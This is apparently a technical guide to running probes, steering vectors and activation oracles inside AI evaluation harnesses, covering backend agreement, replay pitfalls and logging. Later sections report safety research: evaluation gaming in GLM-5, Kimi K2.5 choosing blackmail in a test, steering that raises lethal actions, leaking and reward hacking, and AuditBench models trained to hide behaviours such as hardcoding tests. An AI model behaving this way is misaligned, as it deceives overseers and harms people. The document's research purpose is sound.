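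An NDIF provider would first turn Inspect's messages into a prompt. A trace accepts plain text or token IDs, so the provider has to apply the model's chat template itself, using the tokenizer that nnsight downloads. The reply also consists of token IDs. If it contains a tool call, the provider has to find the call in the decoded text and convert it into Inspect's format. Models format tool calls differently, and vLLM includes parsers for many of these formats, but an NDIF provider would need its own.

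An agent's tools run on the researcher's side, so each turn needs a new NDIF job containing the whole conversation so far. A session does not avoid this, because the server cannot continue until the tool has finished. Over 50 turns, the 0.7 seconds of overhead per job in the paper's test would add about 35 seconds to a run, plus any time in the queue.

The experiment also has to reach the provider, but Inspect's `extra_body` carries text and numbers, not Python functions. A workable solution is to give each experiment a name, such as `patch_residual`, and have the solver send that name with the layer and strength. The provider looks up the function and inserts it into the trace. This keeps the request readable and lets researchers choose experiments from the command line.

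The log needs more than the function's name, because someone may edit the function between two runs. The provider should store the source code of the trace, the vectors it used or a checksum of them, and the nnsight version. It should also store the exact model revision, because nnsight falls back on "main" when the server reports none, and the files under that name can change.

A missing model or a lost connection justifies retrying a job, but code with a bug will fail every time, so retrying it only fills the queue. If the connection breaks after the model has generated an answer, a new job may produce a different one, so the provider should keep the original job's ID and try to collect the finished result before resubmitting the job.

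Much of this work is unnecessary if the researcher only needs activations from finished transcripts. The agent can run in Inspect with the ordinary vLLM provider, and a scorer can then open a trace and replay the transcript on NDIF. The probe runs on the server and returns one number, whereas vLLM-Lens would return 164 MB for a single layer of a 20,000-token transcript. NDIF has to host the model that generated the transcript, and the replay is useful only if NDIF and vLLM compute nearly the same activations from the same tokens.

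## Whether different backends return the same activations

A probe or steering vector made with one library works in another only if both compute nearly the same activations from the same tokens. Many experiments depend on this because researchers often generate transcripts with vLLM and analyse them with Hugging Face Transformers. Ko and colleagues recommend the reverse order for vLLM Hook, in which researchers design the method and choose the layers outside vLLM, then apply the method inside it.

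Libraries can return different quantities under the same name, which can reverse a probe's result. They can also round the same quantity differently, which rarely matters if the text stays the same.

### Weight processing in TransformerLens

HookedTransformer, the older TransformerLens class that Inspect's provider uses, reimplements each architecture. Dumas warns that such reimplementations introduce numerical mismatches with the original models. According to TransformerLens, the class also folds LayerNorm and centres weights by default.

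The normalisation step rescales a vector to x̂ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight g, and the next matrix W then computes W(g ⊙ x̂). Folding merges g into W, which leaves the output unchanged, but a hook after the normalisation now returns x̂ instead of g ⊙ x̂, so a probe fitted to activations from the unfolded model does not fit those from the folded model, or vice versa.

Centring changes the residual stream by subtracting each vector's mean from all its entries. The vector (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1, −1) scores the first vector 3 and the second 0. The model's predictions don't change, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. This problem therefore concerns models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, and not Llama, which uses RMSNorm and doesn't subtract the mean.

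The newer TransformerBridge class keeps the Hugging Face weights, and its activations match those of Transformers. Researchers who want to reuse a probe from an older HookedTransformer study can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to reproduce the old activations. They should leave this mode off for a new probe that will run in vLLM.

### Layer numbers and return types

Layer numbers in the Hugging Face lists are one higher than in nnsight and nnterp. A mix-up is easy to miss because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and the probe may lose a little accuracy instead of failing outright.

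The last layer needs extra care because Transformers returns its output after the final normalisation, while vLLM's own extraction returns it before. Software that picks the best layer automatically can select the last one without the user noticing. This happened in one fold for a 7B mathematics model in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), while all other layers in the paper were raw residual streams. *STONIC* (2026), a study of the values that language models express, avoids the ambiguity by storing the last layer's output and the normalised vector in separate files.

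A library update can also change what a line of code does. Before Transformers 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers returned a tuple with the activation tensor as its first item. Since 4.54, they have returned the tensor itself. The line `output[0][:] += v` used to steer every prompt in a batch of 32. Now `output[0]` holds only the first prompt's activations, so the same line steers that prompt alone and raises no error.

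### vLLM's two tensors

vLLM splits the residual stream between two layers across two tensors. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning by steering, therefore needed a vLLM hook that edits the sum of the two tensors.

The split saves time because it lets a fused kernel add each MLP's output to the residual stream and normalise the result for the next layer in one step, so the GPU reads and writes its memory less often. *Chronicals* (2026), a framework for fine-tuning models, includes pseudocode for such a kernel. It loads the new output and the old residual, adds them, stores the sum as the new residual, and returns the normalised vector. Because the addition happens at the start of the next layer, a hook at the end of layer 16 receives two tensors, the MLP's output h and the residual stream r before h is added.

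Suppose the sweater probe predicts whether Noah knows about the move. For simplicity, the vectors have three entries, and the probe has weights w = (2, 1, −1) and constant b = 0. The probe predicts that he knows if the probability is above 0.5.

| Vector the probe receives | Values | w·x | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream, r + h | (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.82 | Noah knows |
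| MLP output only, h | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.27 | Noah does not know |
| Old residual only, r | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 | Noah knows |

Using h alone flips the verdict, while using r alone gives the right verdict but the wrong probability. The second error is harder to notice because r is the residual stream from half a layer earlier and often resembles the full one.

For ordinary steering, a hook can add αv to either tensor, since the choice doesn't change their sum. If it adds αv to both, the steering is twice as strong. Vitenko's method needs the sum because it scales the steering vector to the length of the current activation. In the example, the sum has length 1.87 and h has length 0.87, so a hook that measured only h would steer at less than half the intended strength.

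### What nnterp checks on loading

Besides checking output shapes and interventions when it loads a model, nnterp checks that each token's attention probabilities add up to 1 and that skipping a layer preserves causality. Researchers can run the same tests on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`. According to nnterp's documentation, an untested architecture probably works if it loads successfully.

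Tests of this kind catch wrong module names and changed return types, but they do not compare activations with those from a second library. The tensor h, which is only half of vLLM's residual stream, would pass the checks on shape and intervention because it has the right shape and changing it changes the model's answer. Switching backends therefore requires a test that compares the vectors from both.

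### Rounding and the rest of the batch

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. The bfloat16 format cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPU kernels usually keep running sums at higher precision, which makes the differences smaller. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the rest of the batch can also change an input's result, because batch size affects how kernels split long sums into blocks.

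Khatri (2026) found in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* that the effect on probes is small when they read the prompt. Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B to classify film reviews and spam messages, then varied the batch size and number format. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the activations of the two 8B models by about 1 per cent of their length. The table gives the percentage of examples on which a final-layer probe's verdict differed between two runs.

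| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same generated tokens in both runs | Different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 |

Most of the changed verdicts come from changed text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of examples. By the twentieth token, 25 per cent of examples had diverged. In 32-bit precision, changing the batch size changed no tokens and none of 201,960 probe verdicts.

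Most of these changes do not show up in accuracy because they go in both directions and cancel out. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points while 2.76 per cent of verdicts changed. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

Khatri used one software stack, batches of at most 16 and two easy tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their harder cases lie closer to the threshold. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found higher rates of changed decisions in a test with repeated prompts in vLLM. Their system and tasks differ too much from Khatri's for a direct comparison, but a researcher should not assume that 0.08 per cent holds for a deception probe on a busy server.

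The number format can also make activations unusable. Gemma 3 4B's activations exceed 65,504, the largest number that 16-bit floating point (fp16) can hold, and in Khatri's runs 80 per cent of the stored fp16 tensors contained no usable numbers. Bfloat16, which is also 16 bits but has a much wider range, did not have this problem.

### vLLM's batch-invariant mode

The operator turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` before the server starts. vLLM then uses kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. The mode requires an Nvidia GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher, such as an A100, or certain AMD or Intel hardware.

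The developers have tested the mode on Llama 3.1, several Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, GPT OSS and others. Of the five large models the vLLM-Lens developers timed, only GPT OSS 120B is on this list. The other four may work, but a researcher would have to check.

Batch-invariant mode makes vLLM's results consistent from run to run, but they can still differ from those of Transformers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only when the model, software and device stay the same. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports bit-for-bit agreement between vLLM and the training framework TorchTitan, using batch-invariant kernels and running vLLM in eager mode, but the reinforcement learning run took 2.4 times as long. Probe experiments rarely need this much precision.

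### Quantised weights

Researchers often store weights in 4 bits to fit a large model on fewer GPUs. *DECK* (2026), a study of hallucinations, compared Llama 3 8B in the 4-bit NF4 format and in fp16 on 1,000 identical token sequences. The last-layer vectors from the two formats had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity differ by about 20 per cent of that length, far more than the 1 per cent Khatri measured when the batch size changed.

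A new probe fitted to the fp16 vectors reproduced the NF4 result, so the information survived quantisation. However, the experiment does not show that a probe trained on one format works on the other without retraining.

Quantisation is at least easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues compress activations into short fingerprints and compare them with fingerprints from a trusted copy of the model. Using only two generated tokens, they could distinguish 4-bit models from the trusted copy almost perfectly.

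### Direct comparisons of vLLM and Transformers

There are few measurements of how well the two libraries agree. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes an interpretability engine that runs on vLLM by default and gives access to 34 places inside a model. Its developers, who run the interpretability site Neuronpedia, compared it with Transformers and other engines on more than 50 models and found several wrong outputs in the other engines. Lin gives no agreement figures, but the comparison scripts are public, so researchers can run them on their own models. The published tests of *vLLM-Lens* cover speed, not numerical agreement.

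Vitenko's results suggest that steering vectors tolerate small differences. Vitenko built one direction offline from a single reasoning trace of Qwen3-1.7B and applied it inside vLLM. Steering with this direction shortened the model's output on a set of school mathematics problems by 45.8 per cent and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Directions built from other traces or more positions worked about as well, although their cosine similarities with each other were as low as 0.93. Rounding differences of 1 per cent are much smaller than the differences between these directions.

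The safest choice is to use one backend throughout. *STONIC* captures activations during the same vLLM pass that generates the answer, and its rules forbid a second pass in Transformers. If an existing probe's training data is available, refitting the probe on vLLM activations is usually easier than tracking down every difference between the backends.

### An agreement test

When refitting is not possible, a harness could run a short test before the experiment. For the sweater probe, 200 stories would be enough to find the larger errors:

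1. Send identical token IDs to both backends. Sending text is not enough, because one library may add a start token or apply a different chat template.
2. Capture the last prompt token's vector at the probe's layer and at the layers on either side. Stop if any value is infinite or not a number.
3. Compute d = |x_A − x_B| / |x_A| for each story and each pairing of layers, where x_A and x_B are the vectors from the two backends.
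4. Run the probe on both vectors and count the stories with different verdicts.
5. For a steering vector, run one story with and without steering in the same batch as an unsteered story. At the steered layer, the first story's vector should change by αv, and the second story's vector should stay the same apart from rounding.

The harness also needs a limit for d. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by running several configurations that they consider acceptable and measuring how much these differ. A harness can do the same by varying the batch size in each backend. Khatri's results suggest that about 1 per cent is normal for an 8B model in bfloat16. Larger differences often point to their cause:

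| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A neighbouring layer matches better | Layer numbers differ by one |
| Only the last layer differs | One backend includes the final normalisation |
| Every entry differs by the same amount | TransformerLens has centred the weights |
| All layers differ greatly in vLLM | The hook reads only one of the two tensors |
| Cosine similarity is about 0.98 | One model is quantised |

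The captured vectors take up about 5 MB per backend for Llama 3.1 8B, and the harness can load the two copies of the model one after the other. A trillion-parameter model may be too large to run in Transformers. The researcher can then test a smaller model with the same architecture, but this doesn't test the code that splits the large model across machines.

A test of this size can miss rare errors. Even if none of 200 verdicts changes, the true rate of changes could be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is too uncertain for a monitor that checks millions of requests. Short stories run on a lightly loaded server also won't reveal faults in split prompts, cached prefixes or mixed batches, so the harness should repeat some of them under load and add a few long transcripts. Because the test uses only prompts, it cannot show how often the two backends would write different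 answers and so give the probe different text.

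## Steering, probes and activation oracles inside an evaluation run

Once a backend returns activations the researcher can trust, the researcher has to decide where in the evaluation to use them. A hook can steer the subject model throughout the evaluation, a scorer can run a probe on the finished conversation, and a solver can query an activation oracle while the sample is still running. In each case, the evaluation can finish normally and the researcher can still misinterpret the score.

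### A steered model in lm-evaluation-harness

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness has a model type for steered models. It began in early 2025 as a student's contribution, called `sae_steered_beta`, for testing how SAE features affect benchmark scores. The user supplied the name of a base model and a CSV file in which each row describes one change to the model. The student's example steers Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

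| Column | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| latent_idx | 12082 | Number of the SAE feature |
| steering_coefficient | 240.0 | Strength |
| sae_release | gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical | Published collection of SAEs |
| sae_id | layer_20/width_16k/canonical | Layer and size of the SAE |
| description | Free text | A note for readers, with no effect on the run |

Feature 12082 responds to text about dogs and obedience. At layer 20, a hook changes the vector of every token to

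x ← x + 240·d

where d is the feature's column in the SAE dictionary. The highest recorded activation of this feature was 125.39, so the hook adds almost twice that amount, on top of whatever the text itself produces. The hook needs only this one column and never runs the rest of the SAE, so steering with a feature is much cheaper than reading all the features.

For a multiple-choice question, the harness computes the log-probability of each possible answer and takes the highest as the model's choice, without having the model generate any text. The first version supported only this kind of request, so it could run the multiple-choice exam MMLU but no task that needs a written answer.

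EleutherAI later took over the code and extended it. In the current README, the model type is called `steered`. It accepts either a PyTorch file of ready-made steering vectors or a CSV file that points to SAEs from SAE-Lens or EleutherAI's own library, Sparsify. The PyTorch file suits the sweater vector, which does not come from an SAE. The harness loads the file once per run and applies it to every question, so comparing ten strengths takes ten runs.

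A comparison of steered and unsteered models can fail unnoticed in Inspect. Suppose a researcher starts two vLLM servers for Llama 3.1 8B, one with steering built in and one without, and gives Inspect both addresses. The UK AI Security Institute warns that Inspect keeps one server entry per base model name, so it would send all requests to the first address. The two sets of scores would then match because they came from the same server. Separate Inspect runs avoid the problem, as does vLLM-Lens, which steers each request separately.

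Older guides mention a hosted alternative, Goodfire, which was once an Inspect provider and offered steering on open models through its own servers. The institute's November 2026 list of providers no longer includes it. Goodfire may still offer the service to customers, but using it from Inspect now requires writing a custom provider.

### Four more correct answers

The student tried the dog feature on MMLU's 100 questions in abstract algebra. Without steering, Gemma answered 30 correctly, and with steering it answered 34. The harness reports a standard error for each accuracy, 0.046 and 0.048, which gives a standard error for the difference of

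√(0.046² + 0.048²) ≈ 0.066

The gain of 4 percentage points is therefore only 0.6 standard errors. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17.

That calculation treats the two runs as if they used different questions. They used the same ones, so a more sensitive choice is a paired test, which counts only the questions where the model changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In the case most favourable to steering, it fixed four answers and spoiled none. If each change were a coin toss, all four would go the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is too high to count as evidence. If steering also spoiled some answers, the evidence would be weaker still, so the difference between 30 and 34 is not significant however the answers pair up.

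The test could hardly have detected harm either. Guessing gives 25 correct answers, so steering that destroyed the model's ability to do algebra would lower the score by only about five points. A researcher would need about 1,250 questions per run to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop that small. An exam on which the unsteered model does well would be a better choice. The researcher can also compare the log-probability of the right answer in the steered and unsteered runs.

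### Benchmarks as a check on side effects

Standard benchmarks are still useful in steering experiments, mainly for checking behaviours the researcher did not mean to change. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) combines 17 datasets into a test suite for this purpose. Seven cover the behaviours it steers (harmful answers, social bias and hallucination). The other ten cover behaviours it never steers, including sycophancy, moral judgement, school science (ARC), expert-level questions (GPQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

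They measure success on the steered behaviours as

effectiveness = average of (y_steered − y) / (1 − y)

where y is the score before steering. If 60 per cent of a model's answers are free of hallucination and steering raises this to 70, it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, which gives 0.25. The formula is harsh on behaviours that start near the top. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent gives −1, enough to cancel four such gains. A second measure, entanglement, captures how much the scores on other behaviours shift.

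Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations caused severe side effects. A researcher therefore can't assume that a method with few side effects on Llama will have few on Qwen.

Before the main test, most of their methods also run ordinary instructions through the model with and without the vector and compare the predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the difference exceeds 10 per cent, they discard the vector. This check catches vectors that damage the model in general, but misses one that makes the model more sycophantic without changing its ordinary answers.

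The wider check is easy to run in a harness. lm-evaluation-harness already has ARC, GPQA and TruthfulQA, so the researcher only has to run them twice, changing the model type between runs. The prompts and scoring stay the same. But small datasets limit what the check can detect. The suite has 110 sycophancy prompts, so with a score near 50 per cent, an unpaired comparison could miss a change of up to 13 points.

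Steering can also make a scorer unreliable without harming the ability it measures. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B, computed from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says a script will check the answer and the other says a human will evaluate it. On 33 competition mathematics problems, steering in either direction lowered accuracy slightly. With strong steering towards the human grader, the model more often put its answer in the wrong format, or gave none and chatted warmly about the problem. A text-matching scorer counts all of these as wrong, so the team had a second model read each attempt and look for the correct answer anywhere in it.

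The same team tested coding by running Inspect's standard agent on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs faults in real software. They found no significant difference between the two steering directions. However, the test environments still contained each project's later history, including the repair. The agent looked up this history in 6 to 15 of 100 attempts, depending on the condition, so some successes may come from copying the repair.

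### A probe as a scorer

The vLLM-Lens developers published a short Inspect scorer that runs a lie-detection probe. It works as follows:

1. The solver finishes, and the TaskState holds the whole conversation.
2. The scorer sends all the messages back to the subject model, with `max_tokens=1` and a request for the activations of layer 21.
3. vLLM converts the messages into tokens again and processes them as a prompt.
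4. The scorer runs the probe on every token's vector and stores the average as the sample's score. It ignores the one new token.

The activations from the pass that generated the answer are gone by step 2, so the probe reads activations from a replay, a second pass over the same text. In principle this makes no difference, because a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same vector whether it has just generated "bucket" or receives it in a prompt.

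The developers present the code as an illustration, and it needs changes before serious use. Python rejects the function as printed because an argument without a default follows one with a default. The scorer also averages over the whole conversation, including the user's text. If the probe gives 0.1 throughout a 1,000-token prompt, and then 0.8 throughout a 100-token lie or 0.2 throughout an honest answer of the same length, the averages are 0.16 and 0.11. The difference between the two answers shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.05, and a longer prompt would shrink it further. The developers note that researchers more typically probe only some of the generated tokens.

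The scorer's list of metrics is empty, so Inspect stores a score for each sample but no overall result. An average over all samples would be of little use. A useful overall result would measure how well the scores separate honest from dishonest samples, for example as the chance that a random dishonest sample scores higher than a random honest one.

A probe that separates honest from dishonest samples well may still be detecting something other than dishonesty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Devbunova's warning that prompt format and other regularities in the text can produce this kind of result. For example, if all the dishonest samples come from role-play prompts with a long system message, the probe may have learned to recognise long system messages. The obvious test is to run the probe on honest samples in exactly the same format.

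### What can differ in a replay

The replay matches the original pass only if the model receives the same tokens under the same conditions. The published scorer does not ensure this, because it sends only the messages and a few settings.

| What differs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Token boundaries | The model wrote "pan" and "try"; the tokenizer now turns "pantry" into one token | Send the original token IDs |
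| Reasoning | The chat template leaves out what the model wrote before its answer | Inspect the prompt that vLLM builds |
| Tool descriptions | The agent had tools, but the scorer passes none | Pass the same tools |
| Steering | The solver's request had a steering vector, but the scorer's has none | Repeat the steering settings |
| Weights | The solver used a LoRA adapter | Name the same adapter |

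Missing reasoning can matter most for a lie-detection probe, because a model may plan a lie in its reasoning and then write a short, plain answer. If the template removes the plan, the replay computes the answer's activations without the plan in context. Replay settings can add to the mismatch. The capture example in *vLLM-Lens* turns off the chat template's thinking mode, which is wrong for a transcript from a model that was thinking.

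Tool descriptions are easy to forget because they are not messages. Many chat templates put them near the start of the prompt, so leaving them out changes the context of every later token.

Whether omitting the steering from a replay matters depends on which layer the probe reads. If the solver steered at layer 16, the replay still gives a probe at layer 12 the right activations, but not a probe at layer 21. Without the steering vector, the replay shows how the ordinary model processes text that the steered model wrote. That can be worth measuring, for instance to find out whether the text alone triggers the probe, but it's a different experiment. If the solver steered only the answer tokens, a replay with steering has to steer exactly those positions.

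Inspect can partly fix the token problems. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's `vllm-completions` provider accepts a list of token IDs instead of text, and vLLM uses them exactly as given. This bypasses the tokenizer and the chat template, so any reasoning and tool descriptions in the original IDs are preserved. Steering and adapters still have to be handled separately.

To replay the exact tokens, the researcher must have saved the token IDs during the original run, because they can't be recovered from the text alone. The token-replay provider accepts only a single user message and has no documented option for returning activations. The vLLM-Lens provider returns activations but extends Inspect's ordinary vLLM provider, so someone has to write a custom provider that combines the two to get activations from an exact replay.

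The alternative is live capture, in which the solver requests activations in the same call that generates the answer. The activations then come from the original run, with its exact tokens, steering and tools. But the researcher must choose the layers before the run and store the vectors until scoring. Replay works with old transcripts and with probes built after the run. A practical compromise is to capture 50 samples live, replay the same samples and compare the probe's scores. If the scores agree, replay is good enough for the remaining samples.

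### An activation oracle during the run

A solver can question the subject model's activations before the sample is over. The example in *vLLM-Lens* does this with two calls to the same server. Applied to the sweater story, the procedure is:

1. The solver requests the layer-16 activations for the story and picks the vector of the last token.
2. It writes a separate conversation with one user message, which contains a placeholder token and the question "Does Noah know where the sweater is?"
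3. It sends this message with the oracle's LoRA adapter, which turns the subject model into the oracle for this request. vLLM-Lens adds the captured vector at the placeholder.
4. The oracle answers in at most 50 tokens at temperature 0, and the solver stores the reply.

The layer where vLLM-Lens inserts the vector is set separately from the layer the vector came from. Both layers, the strength and the norm matching have to be the same as in the oracle's training.

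The placeholder's position includes the tokens that the chat template adds. If a different template adds three more tokens at the front and the position isn't updated, the vector goes on the wrong token, but the oracle still answers in fluent English, so the error is easy to miss. The adapter has an ID number as well as a name, and vLLM uses the number to check whether an adapter is already loaded, so a retrained oracle should get a new number.

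The solver should store the oracle's reply outside the conversation, for example in the sample's metadata. If it appends the reply to the messages, the subject model reads it on the next turn, and the measurement can then affect the behavior being measured.

An oracle can also guess from the question alone. If Noah doesn't know about the move in half of 100 stories, an oracle that ignores the vector and always answers "no" is right 50 times. A better test uses two versions of each story, one in which Noah watches the move and one in which he leaves first. The solver asks the same question with the vector from each version. The answer is evidence about the activations only if it changes with the vector, and even then the oracle may be detecting a word such as "leaves" rather than a representation of what Noah knows.

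Querying the oracle during the run is useful when its answer affects what happens next. A solver can ask the oracle a follow-up question or change the next message to the subject model. The vLLM-Lens developers suggest such a solver for Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor questions another model over many turns. If the evaluation needs the oracle's replies only for its final scores, a scorer can collect them afterwards by replay, subject to the same differences from the live run as the probe.

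### Evaluation awareness in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

Read and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5. They also found evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test, in GLM-5 but not in smaller models. The vLLM-Lens developers give the Kimi K2.5 finding as a reason to study very large models.

One of the institute's tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. In roughly a quarter of its runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and it chose blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. This suggests that recognising the test did not change its behaviour, although the model may also have recognised the test in some of the runs where it did not mention one.

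A model's output text alone cannot show whether it recognizes a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in the survey's scenarios. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models, so results from two harnesses with different system prompts may not be comparable.

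Steering is a more direct test, in which the researcher suppresses the model's representation of being tested and checks whether its behaviour gets worse. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model trained to write Python type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program handles) during evaluation but not in deployment, so the correct behaviour was known in advance. Adding a steering vector made the model act during evaluation as it would in deployment. A text scorer can check this by looking for type hints.

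Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one such vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. The same card reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, had seen the model verbalise awareness of being tested so much that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo lacked white-box access. If so, it could not have run Anthropic's steering test.

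The institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5 with the blackmail scenario. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, that vectors unrelated to testing had effects just as large. One such vector came from two sentences about putting a book on the bottom or the top shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. With steering towards the top shelf, the model did not blackmail and often remarked on being in a test. These details are second-hand, but a separate experiment on another model suggests the same conclusion.

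A commenter on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* compared the post's vector with a random vector of the same length. The table shows results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3. With the post's vector, a positive strength steers towards the automated grader, but the sign has no meaning for the random vector.

| Test | Grader vector, − / + | Random vector, − / + |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal action in a role-play scenario | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% |
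| Leaking secrets in a role-play scenario | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% |
| Reward-hacking gap | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 88.1% / 79.6% | 85.3% / 85.7% |

On TruthfulQA and reward hacking, the random vector did almost nothing, so the grader vector's direction matters there. On leaking, the random vector moved the rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the grader vector, so much of the grader vector's effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The lethal scenario falls in between, at 18 points for the random vector and 70 for the grader vector. Role-play scenarios of this kind seem to be more easily disturbed than exam questions, so they need a random-vector control even after a good result on MMLU or TruthfulQA.

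A simple rule is to run 19 random vectors of the same length as the targeted one, since a single random vector can't show how much their effects vary. If the targeted vector were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 1 time in 20. Unrelated vectors from real sentence pairs, such as the one about the book, are a stricter control because they point in directions the model uses. With per-request steering, all these runs can share one server.

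### What the log must hold

An ordinary evaluation log lets another researcher check a score by reading the text again. With a white-box score, the same text can produce a different number, so the log needs more:

- *The model.* The exact revision of the weights, any adapter with a checksum of its file, and the number format or quantisation. A path such as `./adapters/oracle` is not enough, because someone may replace the file.
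- *The software.* The versions of the harness, engine and plug-in, and the server's settings, including how many GPUs share the model and whether batch-invariant mode was on.
- *The tokens.* The token IDs of every call, or at least the full prompt after the chat template, including tool descriptions and reasoning.
- *The steering.* The vector itself, the layers, positions and strength, and whether norm matching was on. The prompts behind the vector belong here too, and so do the control vectors and their results.
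- *The capture.* Whether it was live or a replay, which layers and tokens it covered, and how the backend numbers its layers.
- *The probe.* Its weights and constant, its training data, the threshold, and how it combines the scores of several tokens.
- *The oracle.* The exact question, the placeholder's position, the source of the injected vector, the sampling settings and the full reply.

Most of this takes little space, and even the steering vectors are small enough to store in full. Full activations take much more, so the log can instead hold the path and checksum of a separate file containing them.

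Inspect does not fill all these gaps by itself. For instance, when a researcher sends token IDs, the message can also carry readable text. This text appears in transcripts and scorers can read it, but vLLM never receives it. If the text and the token IDs differ by mistake, the log shows a prompt the model never received. Steering vectors, like activations, start out as tensors, so the researcher should check that they appear in the log of one sample.

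The most reliable check is to give the log to a colleague before the main run and ask them to reproduce one sample's score on a freshly started server. Any information they have to ask for is missing from the log.

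## How well AI agents do interpretability work

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes and runs experiments on a subject model. There is plenty of interpretability work for such agents, since one circuit can contain dozens of attention heads and one SAE thousands of features. Researchers have tested agents on auditing or predicting a model's behaviour, where white-box tools are optional, and on analysing circuits or features, which requires looking inside the model. Agents explain small circuits fairly well, but when they study behaviour, white-box tools have so far added little to what they learn from text.

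### Audits with and without white-box tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of tool directly in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is hardcoding the test cases of impossible programming problems and presenting the result as a solution.

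An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, questioned each model that had a hidden behaviour and then made ten guesses about what the behaviour was. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right. The agent always had an ordinary chat interface and at most one extra tool, and it audited each model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the white-box tools (an SAE, a logit lens and an activation oracle) read activations from 50 generic prompts. Two others used an honesty or confession vector to steer the model and returned the steered answer next to the normal one. The black-box tools were prefilling (the agent writes the first words of the model's answer), user sampling (the model writes the user's next message) and text completion without a chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions of the black-box tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned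 all the results at once.

| Tool added to the chat interface | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the subject model was trained. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing the model, and others from example conversations. When the training against confession only had models imitate good answers, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models and from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent on the conversation-trained models. When the training also penalised confessions, the same tools lowered success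 by 3.5 and 3.8 points respectively. Over the whole benchmark, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The average includes honesty steering, so it understates how well the better tools performed. Activation oracles and confession steering did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

White-box tools helped the agent find one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. In one document-trained model, it found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. But it found it in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so the information was also available from text. The agent did not find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, with any white-box tool. With scaffolded user sampling, it found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because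 the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

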